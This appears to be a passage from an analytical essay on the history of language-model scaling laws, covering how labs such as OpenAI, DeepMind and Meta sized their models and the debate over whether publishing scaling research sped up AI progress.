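If laboratories had used the Kaplan rule, their large models of 2020 to 2022 would have been close to the size it gives for their compute. The last column of this table uses OpenAI's measured constants, without the correction for batch size.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size under the Kaplan rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 517 billion |
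| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, April 2021 | 200 billion | about 40 billion | 0.2 | 130 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 520 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, September 2021 | 82 billion | 150 billion | 1.8 | 180 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 1,080 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 730 billion |
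| OPT-175B | Meta, May 2022 | 175 billion | about 300 billion | 1.7 | 520 billion |

Only PanGu-α is larger than the Kaplan rule recommends, and that is because its developers trained it so briefly. The others are a third to a half of the recommended size, and their developers trained them on two to three times the recommended amount of text. At Gopher's compute, for example, the rule gives about 115 billion tokens, and DeepMind used 300 billion. Labs that copied GPT-3 therefore made a smaller mistake than if they had followed the rule.

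Labs appear to have copied several of the numbers from GPT-3. Three of the six later models trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, even though they used different amounts of compute. AI21's model had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, which makes sense if AI21 wanted to claim a larger model, but not if it calculated the size.

None of these developers appears to have derived its model's size from the Kaplan rule. Rae and colleagues cited OpenAI for the power law, then trained all six models in the Gopher family on the same amount of text. AI21 relied on different research, about how many layers a network of a given size should have, and built Jurassic-1 with 76 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. Naver plotted its own loss curves to check that they followed OpenAI's law. Its paper described a model with 82 billion parameters, a size Naver chose partly to fill the gap between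 GPT-3's two largest versions, which had 13 and 175 billion. Naver had also announced a 204-billion version. Meta set out to match GPT-3, so it used the same sizes.

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers who trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, did publish the calculation. For a budget at the low end of what they expected, they worked out from OpenAI's laws that they should train a model with about 390 billion parameters on 165 billion tokens. They instead chose 176 billion parameters and far more text, partly because the laws didn't include the cost of running the model afterwards.

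### The formula or the demonstration?

If laboratories ignored the allocation rule, they may still have acted on OpenAI's scaling law, under which loss falls predictably as models grow. But GPT-3 arrived four months later and gave them a second reason to build larger models. It could translate, answer questions and write code after seeing a few examples, which could not have been predicted from the loss curves.

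In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied what had influenced other laboratories. He examined nine models and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than any other factor, including donated computing and free training software. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, though he thinks the figure could be anywhere from one to eighteen months.

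The timing of the publicity supports his view. Public interest in GPT-3 was slight when the paper came out in late May 2020. It rose sharply in mid-July, after people with early access began posting examples of the model writing working software. A graph of falling loss had been public since January without attracting similar interest.

The researchers gave Cottier more mixed accounts. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said his DeepMind colleagues started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for research on communication and alignment. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. A third researcher, who had trained large models at a safety laboratory, guessed GPT-3 moved other groups forward by about a year.

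Irving's account is the most useful, because DeepMind built the first model better than GPT-3. It suggests that some of DeepMind's researchers were persuaded before OpenAI had published either paper, but that GPT-3 helped them win the company's support for the work. A published formula could have helped too. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Kaplan, Brown, Amodei and other Anthropic researchers argued that laboratories were building large models so quickly because scaling was predictable overall and because useful abilities kept appearing. They had measured that predictability themselves, so they had an interest in saying it mattered.

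The scaling-law paper's influence can't be completely separated from GPT-3's, because GPT-3 was also a successful test of the law. A sceptical manager in January 2020 could have said that the trend might not continue, but that was much harder to say in June. The evidence still points mainly to GPT-3. Laboratories copied its size and token count, and the people Cottier quotes talk about GPT-3, not exponents.

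### Did rivals lack the information or the nerve?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had a harsher explanation for why nobody else had built GPT-3 first. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argued that OpenAI's rivals had the means to build it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". OpenAI had published its methods, and the cost was small next to what large companies already spent on research.

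By his account, Google Brain was too interested in products to spend heavily on something so speculative. DeepMind thought it would have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, copying ideas from the brain, and only then make each part larger. Chinese companies had published important work, including Baidu's scaling paper, but easy money from surveillance and online shopping distracted them. OpenAI had less money than Google and couldn't win by DeepMind's methods, so it had little to lose by betting that scale was enough. As evidence, Gwern noted on 26 October 2020 that 152 days had passed since the GPT-3 paper and nobody had published a model with more than 17 billion parameters. (He was counting dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.)

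Gwern's evidence was soon out of date. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month, so it must have been preparing the run when he wrote that the company lacked the vision for one. He had also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. He later acknowledged that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved a long way towards scaling.

His argument does better as an explanation of what happened before GPT-3. Godwin, a former DeepMind employee, gave a similar one in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023). He took it as obvious that DeepMind had the skill and the resources, and looked for the reason in how the company worked:

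- DeepMind liked problems with a clear finish line, such as beating a Go champion or predicting the shape of a protein. Nobody could say what score would count as success for GPT-3.
- A company that judged itself by papers in leading journals would not readily put so much money into what reviewers dismissed as engineering.
- In 2019, nobody knew that lowering a model's loss on internet text would produce such useful abilities. OpenAI was willing to take that risk because it still had something to prove.

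Godwin's last point is partly a defence of DeepMind, because it means that waiting was reasonable given the evidence in 2019. Cottier reached a similar view for Rethink Priorities, finding that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not realised that such models would be useful and that the gains from scale were predictable.

Cottier and Gwern agree that disbelief in scaling was the main thing holding labs back, but Gwern thought the disbelief was philosophical and would survive almost any evidence. The labs' response fits Cottier's view better, because they changed course so quickly that they had probably been waiting for evidence. DeepMind was training a larger model within six months of the GPT-3 paper, and by the end of 2021 there were large models from Korea, China, Israel and the United States.

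### The year after Chinchilla

DeepMind's paper came out in March 2022, when several large models were already trained or in training. Meta had finished OPT-175B in January, too early to use the result. BigScience had started training BLOOM in March. It had planned to use 341 billion tokens, but added another 25 billion because of DeepMind's result, repeating some of the text. That brought BLOOM to 2.1 tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the recommended ratio. Few other teams have said in print that a scaling paper changed a run in progress.

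Teams that could start afresh took about a year to follow Chinchilla. In February 2023, Meta published LLaMA, a family of four models. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's recipe. A month later, the chip company Cerebras released seven open models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. One of the Cerebras researchers was Hestness, who had led the Baidu team that left the question of compute open five years earlier.

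Before relying on the rule for PaLM 2, which it announced in May 2023, Google repeated DeepMind's equal-compute method on its own models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Its best model had 1.04 billion parameters at 10²⁰ operations and 10.7 billion at 10²², so a hundred times the compute called for about ten times as many parameters. Both sizes imply roughly 15 tokens per parameter. Google also warned that the model with the lowest loss isn't always the one that does best on a particular task.

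Google didn't publish the size of the largest PaLM 2 model, but said it was much smaller than PaLM and took more compute to train. CNBC, citing internal documents, reported that it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. These figures are second-hand but fit Google's description. If they are right, Google went from 1.4 training tokens per parameter with PaLM to about 11 with PaLM 2 in thirteen months.

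The Chinese company DeepSeek fitted its own laws for its first large language models, which it described in January 2024. Its researchers thought N was a poor measure of a model's cost, because it leaves out the work of comparing each word with the others in a passage. They replaced it with M, the number of operations the model performs per token, so that C = M × D. Their best fit was

M ∝ C^0.52  and  D ∝ C^0.48

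which is close to equal growth. But the exponent for model size changed with the text. It was 0.45 on an early version of DeepSeek's own dataset, 0.52 on a cleaner version, and 0.58 on OpenWebText2, a smaller public collection. They concluded that the better the data, the more of any extra compute should go into a larger model. This may not hold generally, since Porian's group later got 0.52 on OpenWebText2.

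### Why Meta trained small models for so long

Meta deliberately trained its smaller LLaMA models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. Meta's researchers argued that DeepMind should have considered the compute needed to run a model, not just to train it. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a popular model may use more compute answering its users than it used in training.

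Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If T is the number of tokens it handles over its working life, the total compute is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The second term depends on the model's size, not on how long it trained. When T is large, a smaller model with more training costs less overall.

LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version is a good example. It trained on a trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²² operations. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model with 24 billion parameters and about 460 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with 6.6 × 10²². Meta's choice therefore cost about 18% more to train, and each token costs 45% less to process afterwards. The smaller model comes out ahead once it has handled about 560 billion tokens. In March 2021, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, Meta's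 model would pay back the extra training in about three months. (The formula comes from DeepMind's models and text, so these figures are rough.)

Meta also preferred small models because it was giving LLaMA to researchers who often had only one or two GPUs. The 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single GPU, and it beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests with less than a tenth as many parameters.

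Later open models went much further in the same direction:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest (Meta) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| LLaMA, smallest (Meta) | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 |
| Cerebras-GPT, largest | March 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
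| DeepSeek 67B | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 33 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 15, or 480 per active parameter |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 744 billion, 40 billion active | 28.5 trillion | 38, or 710 per active parameter |

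The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their ratios look close to Chinchilla's if you count all the parameters, but this is probably a coincidence, because DeepMind derived its rule for dense models, in which every parameter adds to the compute needed for each token.

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest recent case of a laboratory using a scaling law to set a model's size. Meta fitted its own curves with DeepMind's equal-compute method and extrapolated them to its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They predicted a best size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. Llama 3 8B, which is far cheaper to run, was trained on about 50 times as much text per parameter. By 2024, the Chinchilla rule was still useful for choosing the size of a company's largest model, but for small models it was mostly a guide to the least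 training worth considering.

### Who gained most?

OpenAI's paper and GPT-3 helped well-funded followers far more than open projects, though both could read the same papers. Rethink Priorities counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to the training of DeepMind's Gopher, and 23 months to the release of OPT-175B, the first model of similar quality that outside researchers could download. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month, but it couldn't get enough processors to train a model as large as GPT-3.

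Newer chips reduced Meta's training costs more than any scaling formula did. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The two models divided their compute between model size and training data in almost the same way, so a better allocation rule can't explain the difference. Meta used newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

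He also estimates that the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds. DeepMind's published formula gives the same figure, but it contains the fitting mistake that Epoch AI later found. With the corrected constants, the saving is closer to 40%, or roughly $5 million at Cottier's price for GPT-3. That is a small sum for a company like Google, but it could determine whether a group that relies on donated computing can do a project at all.

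Users of open models probably gained the most from DeepMind's paper. Once labs understood that they had been training models on too little text, they began to make small models that performed as well as much larger ones. LLaMA's parameters leaked within about a week of its announcement, and by mid-March 2023 hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. DeepMind paid for the 400 experiments behind the rule but never released Chinchilla to the public.

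Few of these users could have trained such a model themselves. In 2022, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company, independent group or government laboratory had built a model like GPT-3 on its own. Longer training made this harder, because a small model trained on a lot of text needs little computing power to run but still needs a lot to train. Meta used about 1.8 million hours of processor time on the four LLaMA models, far more than EleutherAI had been able to borrow.

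## Would others have found the laws without these papers?

Without OpenAI's 2020 paper, someone else would probably have published a law relating loss to compute within about a year, and the correction to that law would probably have taken another six to eighteen months without DeepMind's paper. Both estimates are based on only a few dates. It is much harder to say when another company would have risked the money for a model like GPT-3, and the dispute over whether OpenAI's researchers should have published depends largely on that timing.

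### The case against publishing

Some of the harshest criticism has come from writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors worry about advanced AI. They argue that people who said they put safety first did the work of capability researchers. In their view, few people took the scaling hypothesis seriously in 2020, and convincing more people left less time to make AI safe. They see no good reason for a researcher who wanted gradual progress to tell competitors that larger models would reliably do better.

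These critics concede that the formulas themselves were not dangerous, but they object that the paper drew attention to scaling. They also reject the defence that progress was inevitable, because they think no other company was ready to train a transformer on so much text. They say that even Google didn't commit fully until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that without OpenAI such a product would have arrived at least a few years later.

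The last part of this argument weakens the rest. If rival companies held back until ChatGPT, a paper from January 2020 can't have done much to convince them. The critics' evidence is stronger against GPT-3 and ChatGPT than against the scaling laws. The critics also overstate how long rivals waited, since DeepMind was training Gopher within six months of the GPT-3 paper.

Several of the paper's authors later founded Anthropic, which moved towards the critics' position. In 2023 it said that it rarely published research on AI capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

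### The case for publishing

Defenders of publication reply that there was little left to hide. Baidu had published the pattern in 2017, and MIT researchers published their formula for model size and data before OpenAI published its own. Researchers also took the idea with them when they changed jobs. Amodei had seen it at Baidu, and Geoffrey Irving reportedly brought a memo arguing for larger language models from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Defenders therefore argue that withholding the papers would have kept the public ignorant without stopping the few companies rich enough to act.

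They also argue that nobody can prepare for AI without public evidence of where it is heading. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments tend to act only when they can see what the systems do. Some safety researchers add that faster progress now means somewhat slower progress later, because companies run short of chips, money and trained staff sooner. They would accept that trade because they expect a year of preparation to be more useful once AI is powerful.

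The forecasting defence is a good argument for publishing the curve but a weaker one for publishing the allocation rule, and OpenAI published both. A forecaster needs to know how loss falls with compute, while the best number of parameters for a given compute budget is mainly useful to someone who wants to train a model. The defence also fits badly with another reason people gave for scaling quickly. They said a careful laboratory needed a lead so that it would have time for safety work, and publishing the recipe gives away some of that lead.

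The public evidence also misled some forecasters. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that compute for the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months. Some readers extended the trend, calculated that a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that progress would soon stall. The real growth was probably slower, and DeepMind later found that added compute improved models more than the Kaplan rule had implied. However, DeepMind could correct the rule in public only because OpenAI had published it.

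### How long would rediscovery have taken?

| Earlier result | Later result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's power law for speech, December 2015 | Baidu's laws for four kinds of task, December 2017 | 24 months |
| Baidu's laws for four kinds of task, December 2017 | MIT's formula for model size and data, September 2019 | 21 months |
| MIT's formula, September 2019 | OpenAI's compute law and Kaplan rule, January 2020 | 4 months |
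| Kaplan rule, January 2020 | Chinchilla rule, March 2022 | 26 months |

The four-month gap is the most informative, because OpenAI's researchers say they had finished their work before the MIT paper appeared. Komatsuzaki proposed his allocation rule in June 2019, so three groups published on closely related questions within about seven months. All three knew Baidu's work, so they were independent only of one another.

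Without OpenAI, the field would still have lacked a compute law measured over a wide range and an allocation rule tested on real training runs. MIT's formula already implied both, and a group with more processors could have checked them. A delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, with about a year most likely.

Withholding only the January paper would have gained OpenAI much less time than that, because the GPT-3 paper, published four months later, included a plot of loss against compute and reported that the power law still held. OpenAI would have had to withhold most of that paper as well to keep the curve secret.

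The correction is harder to judge because there is only one interval to work from, the 26 months it took to appear. If such discoveries came at random and at a steady rate, that interval would be compatible with an average wait of anywhere from 9 months to about 40 years. The rate was surely rising, though, as more companies spent millions of dollars on each training run and had reason to check the rule. Altman's reported plan for GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI was already moving away from the Kaplan rule in September 2021. A reasonable guess is therefore that another laboratory would have found the correction six to eighteen months after March 2022.

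That laboratory might not have told anyone. By March 2023 OpenAI was refusing to disclose GPT-4's size. Meta was publishing its models' sizes and token counts, so it would have been more likely to share the laws.

### Why a curve doesn't lead to a bet

Several groups had fitted a scaling law by early 2020, but only OpenAI trained a model with more than a hundred billion parameters that year. Baidu's researchers had forecast models of that size, but Baidu didn't build one, and the MIT group couldn't have afforded to.

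The curve alone was not an obvious reason to spend money. Under OpenAI's compute law, 100 times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, but the formula does not predict whether that would let a model write a working program or only a slightly more fluent paragraph. A company also had to believe that the trend would continue, and even Tom Brown, who led the work on GPT-3, put the chance at about 60%. The readers who foresaw trillion-dollar training runs had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar public figures.

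The defenders' evidence of independent discovery doesn't fully answer the critics, because three groups can find the same curve in the same year without any of them, or their employers, being willing to risk millions of dollars on it. But other companies were also building larger models without relying on a scaling law. Google's T5 had reached 11 billion parameters by October 2019, and somebody would eventually have gone much further. Rethink Priorities' estimate that GPT-3 brought forward work at Google and DeepMind by about six months is better supported than the critics' "few years", because it draws on interviews with people in the field. However, the two figures aren't quite comparable, since the critics were thinking of a popular product as well as the model behind it.

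### What was the correction worth?

DeepMind's correction is easier to value, because researchers can calculate how much compute it saves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the lowest loss a laboratory could expect under OpenAI's law at a range of compute budgets, and the smaller budget that would reach the same loss under DeepMind's. The compute needed fell by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM.

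Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They assumed that DeepMind's formula was true, entered the model sizes given by the measured Kaplan rule, and calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. The saving was 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. They credited the switch from LSTMs to transformers with a 352-fold saving at the same scale.

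The two estimates disagree, although they appear to match. At PaLM's compute, Gundlach's formula gives a 26-fold saving, over six times Ho's figure. This is probably because OpenAI's paper contained more than one answer for the best model size. Minimising its joint formula for model size and data at PaLM's budget gives about 570 billion parameters and 740 billion tokens, very close to what Google built. The measured Kaplan rule gives well over 2 trillion parameters. Ho's group minimised loss formulas, while Gundlach's used the measured rule.

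Gundlach and colleagues also used the constants DeepMind published in 2022, which contain the fitting mistake that Epoch AI later found. The next table repeats the Gundlach calculation with the corrected constants, then applies those constants to the models as companies built them. Each number is the compute used divided by the compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss.

| Training compute | Kaplan rule, published constants | Kaplan rule, corrected constants | Model as built, corrected constants |
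|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²² operations | 3.7 | 2.3 | – |
| GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ operations | 11 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations | 26 | 10 | 1.7 |

The last column is the best guide to what the correction saved real laboratories, because hardly any of them had followed the measured rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe most developers used and that their figure is not causal evidence. All these numbers depend on DeepMind's formula, which is least reliable for very unbalanced models.

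Ho and colleagues fitted a model to the published results of 231 language models and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a 1.6-fold saving in compute is worth about 6 months of progress, with a range of 3 to 10, and a 4-fold saving is worth about 17 months, with a range of 9 to 29. Compute budgets were also doubling about every six months, so a company could have made up for the 1.6-fold inefficiency with about four months of normal budget growth.

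The saving also depends on scale. Gundlach's formula gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ operations and about 20% at 10²⁰. A university group working at those scales would have lost little by following the Kaplan rule, so it would have had less reason to notice the mistake. It could still have found the error by measuring how the best model size grows with compute, as Porian's group later did with models of under a billion parameters. Few people tried before 2022, perhaps because OpenAI's paper seemed to have settled the question.

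### Did the mistake slow anyone down?

Before 2020, researchers usually trained models on a lot of text for their size. If OpenAI had used T5-11B's ratio of tokens to parameters, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with 24 billion parameters. The corrected formula implies that this model would have used 1.24 times the ideal compute, compared with 1.6 times for GPT-3. It would have reached a lower loss than GPT-3 and needed about a seventh as much compute to run.

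The old habit therefore worked better than following the new scaling laws, at least at that scale. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it hadn't collected enough text for such a model and T5 was a different kind of network. But Microsoft and Nvidia used about three times the compute they needed for Megatron-Turing NLG, and OpenAI's paper and GPT-3 had made such an oversized model look sensible.

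So OpenAI's publications sped up AI by persuading companies to build larger models, but also slowed it by encouraging them to build those models inefficiently. The inefficiency probably delayed progress by a matter of months, since budgets were growing so fast. If speeding up AI is the harm, DeepMind's paper is in one respect easier to fault than OpenAI's rule, because it gave every reader a better recipe.

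### Reinforcement learning as a test

Reinforcement learning is a more recent test of what happens when leading companies keep their scaling curves private. In this stage of training, a language model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training program makes successful approaches more likely. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning", but OpenAI did not publish a fitted law.

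Thirteen months later, a group working largely at Meta did. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the field had no predictive methods comparable to those for earlier stages of training. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Their measure was the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

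R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on details of the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so a laboratory that kept such a detail to itself would have had an advantage that others could not have learned from a general formula.

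An allocation rule came a few months later, in March 2026, when Cheng, Xie and colleagues published *IsoCompute Playbook*. It divided the compute for generating practice answers into three parts: the number of problems in each batch, the number of attempts at each problem, and the number of training steps. With a larger budget, making more attempts at each problem worked better, up to a limit. In one series of experiments, the best number of attempts levelled off at 512, and even 2,048 did no better. The university-based group used about 120,000 GPU-hours, a lot for academics but far less than Meta's team had needed.

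The large companies appear to know more than they have published. In February 2026, Patel told Amodei that reinforcement learning had "no publicly known scaling law", although Khatri's had been public for four months. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw the same kind of scaling across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no exponents and did not say how Anthropic divides its compute between reinforcement learning and earlier training.

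The public laws are still weak. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that fitted curves predicted performance later in training better for some mixes of training problems and some kinds of task than for others. In the same month, Google DeepMind researchers published laws that predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute, but only for agents playing two video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, wrote that reinforcement learning still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling. They doubt that every task has a scaling law, because in one of their games the best model size did not grow steadily with compute.

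Secrecy therefore seems to have kept a usable law from the public for about a year, and a good one for at least two, but it held rivals back much less. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek had already used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on one model, and xAI had increased its use about tenfold from one model to the next. Neither company had a published law to follow, but both had seen that o1 worked.

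The comparison probably makes rediscovery look faster than it would have been in 2020, when far fewer people and much less money were available for the search. It also can't settle the argument about GPT-3, because OpenAI had already publicly bet on scale in reinforcement learning.
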